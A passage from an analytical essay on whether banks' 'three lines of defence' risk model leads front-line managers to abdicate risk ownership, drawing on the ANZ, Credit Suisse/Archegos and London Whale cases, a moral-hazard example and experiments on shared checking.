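The broadest evidence comes from the Basel Committee's *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2014). Sixty systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the wider financial system, answered 180 questions and rated themselves from 1 (not implemented) to 4 (fully complied). Most claimed to comply fully with the three lines of defence, but the written comments showed that a few banks (typically fewer than ten, in the Committee's usage) had given business-line duties to the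 second line. A small number said that compliance, legal or other control groups were mainly responsible for assessing the risks of new products and other changes, which is the lending team's job in the app loan example.

Nobody visited the banks to check their answers. A bank has little reason to admit to a fault it doesn't have, so the admissions are credible, and more banks probably had the fault than admitted it. But these banks said they had arranged for specialists to do first-line work, and the questionnaire could hardly have detected abdication by managers. On the first line, it asked only whether the bank had assigned responsibility to business managers and whether it had given them enough resources, tools and training. A bank whose managers ignored a clearly assigned duty could truthfully answer yes to both.

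Inquiries into single banks show more directly what managers do. In 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises Australia's banks, set up an inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia after several incidents had damaged the bank's reputation. The panel's report, *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel), concluded that continued financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank, especially to non-financial risks such as misconduct and breaches of rules. *APRA censures CBA for range of failings* (Kane, 2018) quotes the panel's references to "inadequate oversight", "unclear accountabilities" and "a widespread sense of complacency".

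Unclear accountabilities are a case of blurring, which the panel found as high as the executive committee, where key risks lacked owners. Complacency is closer to abdication but still different, because an executive who has seen years of good profits may stop worrying about misconduct without expecting a specialist to worry about it for him. This could happen even at a bank with no risk department. Commonwealth Bank (2018) responded by promising changes to pay and a consistent operating model of "three lines of accountability", rather than concluding that dividing the work had been a mistake.

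Findings at ANZ, another Australian bank, bear more directly on first-line ownership. In April 2025, APRA raised the extra capital ANZ must hold from A$750 million to A$1 billion and accepted the bank's court-enforceable undertaking to repair its management of non-financial risk (APRA, 2025). The regulator relied partly on Oliver Wyman's *Global Markets Business Review* (2025), a study of ANZ's trading business after allegations of misconduct there. The consultants read over 1,400 documents, held over 110 interviews and received about 3,500 survey responses.

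The consultants found that the business's desk risk managers, whose job was to help the traders manage risk, had gradually taken on duties from both the front office and the bank's separate risk department. Front-office supervisors had failed in some of their duties. Traders took too little part in fixing known faults, which added to the ambiguity about who owned the risks and left the traders with weaker skills. Banking Day quotes the consultants' further conclusion that the way the business ran the three lines had "diminished" front-line accountability for non-financial risk.

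This is some of the better evidence for the critics, because it describes specialists eroding the risk ownership of the people they were helping. It also suggests how the problem can reinforce itself, since traders who get no practice at managing a risk will need more help with it later. However, ANZ counted its desk risk managers as first line. Oliver Wyman faulted the separate second line for sometimes challenging the business too little. The consultants also thought the model was "well designed" but that ANZ had not carried it out as intended.

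A later review covered the whole bank. According to ANZ's *Root Cause Analysis Summary* (2025), employees tended to view the management of non-financial risk as separate from their own responsibilities, and their preference for staying "in their own lane" led them to assume that someone else would address problems. That is very close to abdication. But the same review also found:

- blurred accountability, because treating risk as "everyone's business" had sometimes led to people not being held accountable;
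- incapacity, because named risk owners could not always see the whole of the process they answered for;
- specialists taking over, because second-line staff carried out some first-line activities.

ANZ had so many faults that it is hard to tell how much of the weak ownership of risk came from people relying on specialists. There is also little evidence yet on whether the bank can reverse it. Promontory (2026), which is reviewing the repairs, judged them on track at the end of March 2026 but still at an early stage.

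A more recent case shows that a manager's failure to act can coincide with a gap in the documents that assign responsibility. In August 2026 APRA began court proceedings against Bendigo and Adelaide Bank over a 2023 cyber-attack on its Alliance Bank business. Mondaq's *APRA Targets Cyber Governance Failures* explains that the bank had removed Alliance Bank's technology from its chief technology officer's statement of duties and given it to nobody else. For a year, no senior executive's statement covered that technology, so the risk had no formal owner who could abdicate it.

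However, the head of Alliance Bank had received a warning. Mondaq's *APRA v Bedingo And Adelaide Bank* reports that after an attack in October 2022, the company hosting the software recommended changes to fix weak passwords and the lack of multi-factor authentication. The bank had made none of them when an attacker took 154 payments from customers' accounts in March 2023. If the head of the business left the matter to technology staff, that would be abdication, unless he or she had no power over the software, which would make it incapacity.

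### Credit Suisse and its client Archegos

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when a single client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay what it owed. Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Four of the bank's directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. The resulting *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (Credit Suisse, 2021) draws on more than 80 interviews and gives an unusually full account of what each line knew.

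Archegos bet on share prices, increasingly through swaps. Under these contracts, the bank paid Archegos when the chosen shares rose, and Archegos paid the bank when they fell. The bank could hedge against price changes, so its main risk was that the shares would fall sharply and Archegos would fail to pay. To protect itself, the bank took a deposit called initial margin. In 2019 Archegos asked for a lower margin rate, and the bank cut it from an average of 20% of a position's value to 7.5%.

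The deposit was also fixed in dollars when each swap began. On a position of $100 million, Archegos would deposit $7.5 million. If the shares then doubled in value, the bank's exposure would be $200 million, and the same deposit would cover only 3.75% of it. The bank had a contractual right to ask for more, but did not use it when Archegos's holdings passed the agreed thresholds, which happened regularly.

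On paper, the duties were reasonably clear. The first line was Prime Services, the business that financed hedge funds and similar clients. Its own risk team set margins and checked that clients stayed within their limits. The second line was the independent credit risk department, which set those limits and rated each client. Internal audit, the third line, had reviewed a $214 million loss on another fund, Malachite, in 2020. After that review, the bank created a committee of senior business and risk executives to examine its riskiest clients. Two of the weaknesses identified after Malachite, fixed margins and too little attention to breached limits, reappeared with Archegos.

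Two of the limits matter here. One capped potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank would lose if Archegos defaulted, excluding the worst 5% of cases. The other capped the loss in a simulated market crash.

| Date | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure was more than ten times its $20 million limit. | The credit risk department asked Prime Services if it was comfortable with the margins. It said yes. |
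| July–August 2020 | The simulated loss reached $828 million, against a limit of $250 million. | Prime Services proposed a milder simulation, and the credit risk department eventually agreed. |
| September 2020 | The new committee heard that Archegos had large, concentrated positions and heavy borrowing. | It set no deadline for reducing them and did not discuss Archegos again for nearly six months. |
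| January–February 2021 | The credit risk department downgraded Archegos. | It also recommended a higher limit on potential exposure, and doubled the limit on the simulated loss. |
| February 2021 | Engineers told the head of Prime Services' risk team that existing rules for Archegos's other trades would require $3 billion more margin on its swaps. | He asked for a gentler set of rules. The investigators saw no evidence that he told the credit risk department about the $3 billion. |
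| 8 March 2021 | The committee heard that Archegos's swap positions totalled $20 billion, four times those of the next-largest client. | It asked for tighter margin rules within weeks or, failing that, another $250 million. |
| 11–19 March 2021 | Archegos was ignoring the bank's proposal for new margin rules. | Both risk teams approved payments of $2.4 billion back to Archegos. |
| 24 March 2021 | Archegos said it could not meet the next day's demands for cash. | Staff told the head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer, neither of whom could recall hearing of Archegos before. |

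Several people could have acted much earlier. Prime Services could have demanded more margin at three days' notice, or ended the swaps. The credit risk department could have refused the milder simulation and the higher limits, or taken the matter to more senior executives. The committee could have set a deadline in September. The extra $3 billion would have covered more than half of the eventual loss if Archegos had posted it. Archegos might well have refused and moved its business elsewhere, as Prime Services feared, but then another bank would have carried the risk.

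### Who abdicated at Credit Suisse

The swap traders fit the description best. They said credit risk was not their responsibility, skipped the credit checks they should have made before trading and relied entirely on Prime Services' own risk team. That team was part of the first line, as were ANZ's desk risk managers. At both banks, front-office staff left risk to specialists within the business, so merging the second line into the business would not necessarily have stopped them from doing so.

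The two co-heads of Prime Services are a less clear case. Neither believed he "owned" the American swaps business, and neither actively managed it, so accountability was blurred at the top of the first line. Overwork made this worse, since both had several jobs and received more reports than they could absorb. They were not members of the committee that discussed Archegos, and nobody invited them to its September meeting.

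The head of Prime Services' risk team had come from sales, where he had looked after Archegos as a client for years. He had no background in running a risk team, and this explains part of his conduct. A credit risk analyst saw the danger in 2020 and complained to his supervisor that a salesperson was learning the job from people who would not stand up to clients. But inexperience doesn't explain why he asked for more lenient rules after learning that the existing ones would require $3 billion.

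Prime Services seems to have pressed on knowingly. It had reports showing the breaches, and it resisted the specialists' attempts to reduce the risk. When the credit risk department suggested asking for another $1 billion in February 2021, Prime Services objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and the bank settled for $500 million. A manager who relies on the risk department to keep her safe has no reason to argue against its precautions. The investigators left open whether the business had ignored the danger or lacked the competence to understand it, but neither explanation requires that it was relying on the second line.

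The credit risk department relied more on Prime Services than the other way round, accepting its assurances, repeating its arguments for going easy on the client and letting it work without deadlines. Some junior risk staff raised the alarm, but their seniors gave them little support. The case is therefore strong evidence for the critics' fourth premise, that specialists may fail to make up for careless managers, but much weaker evidence that the specialists made the managers careless.

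Staff had one excuse for ignoring the breaches, which was that in January 2020 the bank had changed how it calculated potential exposure, and both risk teams came to distrust the figures. The investigators accepted this but thought the other warnings were more than enough. The bank later punished people in both the business and the risk department. Bloomberg reported that it sanctioned 23 people, removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay.

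### The London Whale

JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses of 2012 are further still from abdication. London traders in the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. After the office exceeded one limit in January, the bank adopted a new risk model, developed within the office, that roughly halved the measured risk. The subcommittee also found that traders had recorded their positions at prices that hid part of the losses.

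Traders who dispute how the bank measures a risk, and choose prices that make it look smaller, are paying close attention to that risk. According to the subcommittee, these traders knowingly pressed on. Their senior managers are harder to judge. An executive who sees one limit after another breached and does not intervene has abdicated only if the reason was trust in the risk staff. The executive may equally have trusted the traders or a record of past profits.

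Both banks had limits that triggered repeated warnings, but exceeding a limit had few consequences. Reminding traders that they own the risk would not have addressed this more obvious fault.

### Why inquiries into failures can mislead

Supervisors and boards mostly commission inquiries after something has gone wrong, so the reports can show in detail how a failure happened, but not how often banks with the same structure avoided one. Suppose 100 banks all have three lines of defence, ten of them suffer a large loss, and inquiries find weak first-line ownership of risk at eight of those ten. Whether weak ownership is associated with large losses depends on how common it is at the other 90 banks, which nobody investigated.

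| Banks with weak ownership among the 90 that avoided a large loss | Large losses among all banks with weak ownership | Large losses among all other banks |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 8 out of 80 (10%) | 2 out of 20 (10%) |
| 9 | 8 out of 17 (47%) | 2 out of 83 (2%) |

In the top row, weak ownership is just as common among banks that avoided large losses, so it does not predict them, whereas in the bottom row it is a serious warning sign. The ten inquiry reports would be identical in both cases.

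Several banks financed Archegos, which allows a small comparison. Hetzner (2021) put their combined losses at $10 billion, of which Credit Suisse bore just over half. Others reacted in time, according to BDO's *Credit Suisse and the Archegos collapse*, and the chief executive of Goldman Sachs said his bank avoided losses because of its "prompt action". Large banks generally have separate risk functions, so having one cannot explain why Credit Suisse fared worse than the banks that escaped. The difference may have been how well those functions worked and how the business treated them, but there is no report on a bank that escaped comparable to the 165-page report on Credit Suisse.

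Investigators also know that Archegos later defaulted. At the September 2020 meeting, the committee heard that Archegos's shares were easy to sell and that it had never missed a margin call, even in the turbulent markets earlier that year. These points sound complacent now, but some clients with similar records presumably never defaulted.

Whoever commissions an inquiry can also affect what it covers. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, points out that American rules required a board or chief executive to review quarterly risk reports on the units that held the swaps, and that the investigators hired by Credit Suisse's directors did not mention this duty. Omitting such a duty may make the business and its risk staff look more responsible for the failure than they were.

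The ANZ reviews partly avoid the selection problem. APRA's chair said he would not wait for a serious problem to emerge, and Oliver Wyman found no significant risk events in the trading business beyond the isolated cases of misconduct. Weak ownership can evidently persist for some time without a disaster. But ANZ had already drawn the regulator's attention, so it was not a typical bank. Even a fair sample of banks with three lines would not test the weaker claim, because managers at every bank in it would have specialists to rely on.

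## Moral hazard between the lines

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care, or more risk, when someone else will bear part of any loss. The term comes from insurance. A cyclist whose policy covers theft may start using a cheaper lock, because a theft would now cost her little. She still knows that the bicycle is hers and that locking it is her job, but she has less reason to lock it well.

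Inside a bank, the second line's review works like an insurance policy. Helen submits unsafe loan designs because the risk department can refuse them, so she is covered against some of her own mistakes. Unlike an insurer, which pays after a loss, the risk department prevents the loss, so its review can protect the bank even while it weakens Helen's reason to be careful. And while a policy states what it covers, Helen can only guess how many of her mistakes the risk department will catch.

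Insurers also limit moral hazard in ways that a bank might not copy. They make customers pay the first part of each claim and raise their premiums afterwards. Helen faces no such cost when the risk department refuses a design.

### When it pays to stop checking

An example with invented numbers shows when a manager in Helen's position would stop taking care. Her unit proposes 100 deals. Checking a deal properly costs the unit 1 and cuts the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to 2%. A flaw that gets through costs the bank 100, and Helen's unit bears 25 of that. The risk department catches a share *d* of the flaws, and Helen pays nothing for those.

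Checking lowers the chance of a flaw by 8 percentage points. But it saves Helen money only on flaws that the risk department would have missed, a share of 1 − *d*. If she thinks only of her unit's results, she checks when

0.08 × 25 × (1 − *d*) > 1.

With no risk department, *d* is zero and the left side is 2, so checking is worth twice what it costs. The left side shrinks as the department improves, and she stops checking once *d* passes 50%.

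| Share of flaws the risk department catches | Does Helen check? | Deals with a flaw when proposed | Harmful deals that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no department) | Yes | 2% | 2% |
| 40% | Yes | 2% | 1.2% |
| 60% | No | 10% | 4% |
| 80% | No | 10% | 2% |
| 90% | No | 10% | 1% |

When the department improves from catching 40% of flaws to 60%, harmful deals more than triple. The bank is then worse off than with no risk department, consistent with the stronger claim. The department makes up for the lost care only if it catches more than 80% of flaws. Making weak risk staff somewhat better could therefore do harm, although making them much better would help.

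Now suppose the bank charges Helen's unit 5 for every flaw the risk department catches. At *d* = 60%, checking saves her 0.08 × (25 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.6) = 1.04 per deal, just above its cost. She starts checking again, and harmful deals fall from 4% to 0.8%, lower than in any row of the table.

A charge of 5 is barely enough, and Helen would again stop taking care if the department caught more than 62.5% of flaws. At *d* = 90%, the charge would have to be above 11. With a charge of 25, a flaw would cost her the same whether or not the department caught it, so the department's quality would no longer affect how careful she was. The moral hazard arises when a caught flaw costs her less than a missed one.

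Less checking can benefit the bank. Each check costs 1 and saves the bank 0.08 × 100 × (1 − *d*), which is less than 1 if the department catches more than 87.5% of flaws. At 90%, checking all 100 deals would cost 100 and prevent harm worth only 80, so the bank is better off if Helen doesn't check. Between 50% and 87.5%, the bank would benefit if she checked, but she has stopped because she bears only a quarter of the loss.

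Helen decides whether to check based on the catch rate she expects, but the harm depends on the real rate. If she believes the department catches 60% of flaws and it really catches 30%, she stops checking and 7% of deals cause harm. A bank that exaggerates the quality of its risk department to its own managers may make them as careless as a good department would, even though its own department misses more flaws.

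The example leaves out several things that would make real managers more careful than Helen:

- Professional pride. A manager who hates to have a colleague find her mistakes already pays a kind of charge for each flaw caught.
- Delay. When the risk department sends a deal back, the unit has to rework it and may lose the customer, which also works like a charge.
- Learning. Challenge can teach managers what a bad deal looks like. If it cut the flaws in unchecked deals from 10% to 4%, a department that caught 60% of them would leave 1.6% of deals harmful, fewer than with no department, even if Helen never checked again.

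The catch rate may also change with the number of flaws. A small risk department could struggle if bad deals arrived five times as often. But people tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, as Cymek (2024) explains in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* in connection with breast cancer screening and airport baggage checks. A risk department that hardly ever sees a flaw may therefore catch a smaller share than one that sees them every week.

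### Why splitting a loss weakens care

Holmstrom (1982) studied a related problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, long before the three lines became popular. He considered a group whose members' separate efforts produce one joint result. If nobody can observe those efforts, pay can depend only on the result, and each member is tempted to leave the work to the others.

The reason is a matter of arithmetic. In the notation of Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, the team produces output *x* and member *i* receives a share *s*ᵢ(*x*). The members divide the whole output among themselves, so the shares add up to *x*. Now suppose that a little more effort from one member would produce another pound. The team gains if that effort costs the member less than a pound, but the member will make it only if it costs less than his own share of the pound. To give everyone enough reason to work, each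 member would have to receive the whole of any extra pound. But the shares of that pound must add up to one pound:

*s*₁′(*x*) + *s*₂′(*x*) + … + *s*ₙ′(*x*) = 1.

Two or more team members can't each receive the whole of every extra pound the team earns. In a partnership of ten equal members, each gets 10p of every extra pound and so does too little work.

Holmstrom's solution is an outsider who can pay the team less than it produced. For example, the outsider might hand over the full output if it reaches a target and nothing if it falls short, so that slacking by any member would leave every member with nothing. He suggests that this gives firms with separate owners an advantage over partnerships. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that such contracts do not generally produce the ideal effort if the members dislike risk. He also analyses a "massacre" contract, which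 punishes all but one member after a bad result.

When a flaw gets past both lines of defence, the two lines resemble a small team. If the bank splits the resulting loss of 100 between Helen's unit and the risk department, each bears less than 100 and has too little reason to prevent the loss. Charging each the full 100 would give both enough reason. A board can do this because it is outside both lines and need not make the charges add up to the loss. The same reasoning counts against the vague rule that lending, risk and audit "share responsibility", if sharing means each bears a third of the consequences.

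But a bank with a risk department knows more than Holmstrom's outsider does. Each flaw the department catches is a record of something Helen's unit missed, so the bank can charge her for it separately. Part of Holmstrom's paper is about the value of this kind of informative monitoring. His theory therefore explains both why shared losses make people careless and why a second line that keeps good records could make the first line more careful.

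### Why more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argued that extra guards could make a site less secure, for three reasons.

Common-mode error occurs when safeguards that look separate fail together from the same cause. A bank has this problem if its risk staff rely on the lending team's estimate of fraud. Social shirking occurs when each guard does less because others are on watch. Overcompensation occurs when people feel safer and so take bigger risks, like a board that lends three times as much because it has a risk department. Shirking is the closest of the three to Helen's behaviour.

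Sagan considered how shirking could affect a crew if each added person made everyone about 15% less reliable. According to Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, he found that a crew of two or three would still do better than one person, but a larger crew could do worse. Suppose, for illustration, that one guard alone notices 90% of intruders, that each added guard lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, and that guards miss intruders independently. Two guards at 75% each would together notice about 94% of intruders, three also about 94%, four about 91%, and five only 83%.

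On these numbers, it is worth adding a second checker but not a fifth. A bank with three lines, which would seem to be within the safe range, can easily have more than three groups looking at the same deal if it is large: the front office, desk risk managers, a "1B" control team, compliance, the risk department and internal audit.

These arguments show what could happen. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a guard force using Sagan's hypotheses and found support for two of the three, including common-mode error. Such a simulation can confirm that a conclusion follows from assumptions about guards, but not that real guards behave that way. Bunn, replying to Sagan in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, suggested other ways in which extra guards might do harm, such as by weakening guards' belief that they are valued members of a team,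 and cited interviews suggesting that this sort of harm was occurring at some US nuclear plants. Yet he concluded, as Sagan accepted, that the arguments are a reason to think carefully about the number of guards and do not prove that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

### Two people watching at once

In the best-known experiment on shared duties, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. The students then heard what seemed to be one of the others having a seizure, which was in fact a recording. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who believed one other student was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were.

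Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues, covering more than 7,000 participants, confirmed that people help less when others are present. The average effect was moderate, about a third of a standard deviation, and weaker in dangerous emergencies. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Norman likens shirking guards to these bystanders. But guards and lending managers, unlike the bystanders, have an assigned duty.

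Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have studied people who do have such a duty. They define social loafing as putting less effort into a task as part of a team than one would alone. In Cymek and colleagues' experiment, 36 people, almost all students, worked in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Each had two tasks of their own and also had to check an automated process by opening the raw data behind its decisions. Some believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same process and that only the pair's joint performance would count, but the workstations were not connected.

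Participants who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 decisions. Those who thought they had a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. The combined checks of two such people covered 125 decisions, which was not a statistically significant improvement on one person. The gap widened over the 48-minute task, as people who thought they had a partner checked slightly less and people who worked alone checked slightly more. Yet those with a partner did not report feeling less motivated.

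In a later pair of experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) found that people who shared the monitoring detected 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone. Again, two people together did no better than one. But participants who expected to hear afterwards how well they had done individually checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than one person did.

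This is good evidence that sharing a task can make people careless. It also suggests that the remedy can be cheap, since the participants needed only the prospect of individual feedback. For Helen, the equivalent might be a monthly list of the flaws that the risk department found in her deals, even if the flaws cost her unit nothing.

### One check after another

The two lines of defence often work in sequence, with a first-line employee preparing a deal and the risk department then reviewing it. Critics mainly worry that the person who goes first will put in less effort, but experiments have mostly found that first checkers do not.

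Cymek tested this with a task modelled on breast cancer screening. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, moving a small window across each image to bring parts into focus. One image in ten contained an E. Some people worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second member of a team. Cymek recorded how long they searched, how much of each image they uncovered and how many letters they found.

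In her first experiment, with 60 participants, the second checker could not see what the first had found. Neither checker loafed. People working alone found an average of 3.6 of every nine letters in the images, first checkers 4.5 and second checkers 4.1, differences small enough to be chance. Together, the two checkers in a team found 6.4, far more than one person.

In her second experiment, with 57 participants, the second checker could see the first one's marks. The first checkers spent 8.9 seconds on each image, and people working alone spent 7.6. The difference just missed statistical significance, but it suggests that people may try harder if a colleague will see their work. The second checkers spent 7.0 seconds, which was significantly less than the first checkers but not people working alone, and they raised the fewest false alarms. For the last quarter of the images, Cymek removed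 the marks to simulate a good colleague performing badly, and the second checkers found about as many letters as people working alone.

Cymek also reviews earlier experiments that fit this pattern. In one, people inspecting images of a copper component found as many defects when they expected a second inspection as when they worked alone. In another set, in which people checked the quality of chemicals, first checkers did not loaf, whether or not a colleague would see their ratings, but second checkers loafed substantially when they could see the ratings of a highly reliable colleague.

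The null results for first checkers are limited by Cymek's sample of about 20 people per group, which was enough to detect a large difference between groups but not a small one. In both experiments, though, her first checkers found slightly more letters than people working alone, so there is no sign of the loss of care that the critics predict.

Second checkers seem to respond to how reliable the first checker is. In a study of document checking that Cymek describes, they spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had gone first, but not when a less reliable person had. In a second experiment on the copper component, participants who were told that their partner was very experienced searched as well as those who were told nothing about the partner's experience. The partner found only 66% of the defects, and people apparently trusted what they saw of a colleague's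 work more than the colleague's reputation.

This supports one assumption in the Helen example, that people relax behind a reliable checker and stay alert behind a poor one. But in these experiments the person who relaxed was the second checker, who in a bank would be the risk officer. Credit Suisse's credit risk department behaved similarly when it accepted the business's assurances about Archegos. The experiments therefore support the critics' fourth premise, that specialists fail to make up for lost care, better than their third, that managers take less care because of the specialists.

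A decline in care can also be hard to measure. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects on images of circuit boards, either alone or after an industrial robot had supposedly inspected them. The robot marked every defect correctly for three-quarters of the session and then missed five. People who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Yet the two groups searched for about as long, uncovered about as much of each board and felt equally responsible. The researchers suspect that people in the robot group looked without paying full attention. If so, a bank that counted completed reviews, or the hours managers spent on them, might see no change when care declined.

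### Double-checks at work

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues reviewed research outside healthcare in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (2023) and found only nine quantitative studies: two on aviation, three on chemical manufacturing and four psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect more errors than one in any of them. But in Cymek's experiments, published the following year, teams found far more errors than people working alone, so the review's result does not hold for every kind of double-check.

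How the two people work together seems to matter. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) asked 198 people, working in pairs, to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. A risk officer who reads Helen's assessment before forming her own view gives up some of that independence.

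Hospitals use double-checks widely, especially for giving medicines, but the second check can easily lose its independence. In a ward study reported by the nursing site IVTeam, observers watched 3,563 occasions when hospital rules required a double-check. Only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5%, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the second check. The study shows that two signatures may represent much less than two separate judgements, though it cannot show that the nurses were less careful because they had a colleague.

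*Double Check on Double Checks* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2019) finds few high-quality studies of whether double-checks prevent medication errors, but says the literature suggests they reduce errors by about 30%. It also warns that supervisors who check other people's work may miss 10% of errors or more. Elsewhere, Patient Safety Solutions recommends reserving double-checks for a few high-risk medicines and error-prone tasks such as calculations, because a check that staff must do constantly can become perfunctory. In interviews that Cymek cites, healthcare workers raised similar concerns, including that staff feel less responsible, skip checks when they are busy and defer to senior colleagues.

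Cymek also describes mixed results from breast cancer screening, where two radiologists often read the same images. Some studies found that the second reader helped catch slightly more cancers, others found no difference, and one found that extra false alarms outweighed the gain. None of these studies measured how hard each radiologist looked, so loafing is only one possible reason for the disappointing results.

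### Two people who must both agree

Banks and governments also use the four-eyes principle, under which at least two people must approve a decision. Experiments on it have mostly studied bribery, so they test whether a second person stops deliberate wrongdoing, rather than whether having one makes people careless.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), participants played a client and a public official. The client could offer a bribe, and the official could reject it, take it and do nothing, or take it and provide a corrupt service. The service earned the client 16 units and cost the official 4 and the public 24. In other versions, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice stood.

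Schikora found that corruption rose when officials acted in pairs and each had a veto. If officials had decided independently, the veto should have reduced corruption, because with 60% of them willing to take part, both members of a pair would be willing only 36% of the time. In the pairs' messages, arguments about profit dominated and crowded out altruistic ones. Pairs were also better at building the trust with the client that a corrupt deal depends on.

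Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) describes a study in China and Germany in which groups of three who could talk to each other were no less corrupt than individuals. But Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2018) found that the principle reduced bribery when participants played a bribery game repeatedly, though not when they played it once. They put the second person on the briber's side, so that two people had to agree to pay, and did not let them communicate.

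Communication may explain the difference, as Horten suggests, but the experiments also differed in which side had the extra person. Some banks place risk managers on the trading floor, where they learn more about the trades by talking to the traders every day. If Horten is right, the same conversations could draw them into a shared interest in approving the trades. That would be a failure of challenge rather than moral hazard, because the traders would not be relying on anyone to catch their mistakes.

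### From the laboratory to a bank

The experiments apply best to tasks that both lines do at the same time, such as monitoring the weekly fraud figures on the app loan. The head of lending relied on the risk department to do this, much as participants in the simulated control room relied on a partner.

The findings on loafing apply less well to designing or pricing a loan, because the two lines do different jobs. Cymek notes that loafing is more common when team members' work is redundant and when nobody can identify or judge each person's contribution. Only the lending team can design the loan, and if the risk department finds a flaw, it is usually obvious who made it. Managers also have careers at stake, so they may behave like the participants who expected individual feedback. But this holds only if the bank records who did what and managers accept responsibility for their part. The co-heads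 of Prime Services at Credit Suisse might not have accepted that responsibility.

The problem could get better or worse over time. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* quotes the researchers behind the circuit-board experiment, who expect a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback. Participants in a laboratory also know that someone is watching them. Cymek says that researchers need to test skilled workers in real workplaces. But the experiments suggest that people stay careful when working with a colleague they have seen make mistakes, and a manager who has worked with the same risk department for ten years has had many chances to see its mistakes.

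The most important difference is that first checkers in the laboratory could save effort by loafing but earned nothing from an error that got through. Helen earns revenue from every deal the risk department approves, including the bad ones. The encouraging results for first checkers therefore do not rule out moral hazard in a bank. The bribery experiments did offer money for doing harm, but the people who shared the decision had the same job and the same interest in the bribe.

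None of these experiments gave one person deals to sell and another the power to refuse them. An experiment that did could vary how many flaws the reviewer catches, to test whether sellers stop checking once the reviewer is good enough. It could also test whether charging sellers a small amount for each flaw caught makes them start checking again.

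## Whether the fault lies in the model or in how firms apply it

Defenders of the three lines have a ready answer to cases like ANZ and Credit Suisse, which is that the people involved did not follow the model. Set out in steps, the defence is:

1. Under the model, first-line managers own the risks they take.
2. Where managers left a risk to specialists, the firm was not following the model.
3. A failure at a firm that was not following the model is no evidence against it.
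4. So cases of abdication are no evidence against the model.

The Basel Committee's guidance and the IIA's 2013 paper clearly assign ownership of risk to the first line, though the IIA's 2020 revision is vaguer about who is accountable for losses.

Premise 2 treats the manager and the firm as one. Helen, who sends the risk department twenty loan designs without screening them, neglects her duty to assess her own risks. Her bank may still have done everything the IIA asks: made her responsible for the risk, given her staff and training, and set up a separate department to challenge her. Nothing in the IIA's model requires the bank to ensure that she faces consequences when a design is refused. If she stopped checking because there were none, she abdicated her responsibility even though the bank followed the model.

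Most of the dispute is about premise 3. Medical researchers face a similar question when patients stop taking a drug. Suppose a drug cures most people who take it but makes half of them so sick that they stop. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe it needs to know how all the patients fared, including those who stopped, so researchers usually count everyone they assigned to take it.

A regulator deciding whether to recommend the three lines has to consider how banks will apply the model in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year a large loss hits 2% of banks that apply the model well, 10% of those that apply it badly, and 5% of banks with no separate risk functions. Large losses are then less common at banks that apply the model well than at banks without it. But if half the banks using the model apply it badly, 6% of them suffer a large loss each year, and the regulator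 would do better not to recommend it. With these numbers, the recommendation helps only if fewer than three in eight banks apply the model badly.

Critics can therefore reply that a design is at fault if it predictably leads people to break its rules. A high rate of violations is not enough to show this. Many drivers speed, but few people conclude that roads would be safer without speed limits. In the example, the banks that apply the model badly might be careless banks that would lose money under any arrangement. To blame the design, critics have to show that separate risk functions cause managers to neglect their risks, and that managers would neglect them less under some other workable arrangement.

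### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

Both sides expect to find abdication at some banks with three lines. They should disagree about what happens when a bank changes something.

| Change at the bank | If the design is at fault | If poor application is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| It creates its first separate risk department. | Managers' own checks get worse, even if everyone's duties are clear. | Managers' checks get worse only if duties or consequences are unclear. |
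| It gives its risk staff more skill and standing. | Managers relax further. | Managers take at least as much care as before. |
| It names an owner for each risk and sanctions owners who neglect it, but keeps all three lines. | Abdication stays common. | Abdication becomes rarer. |

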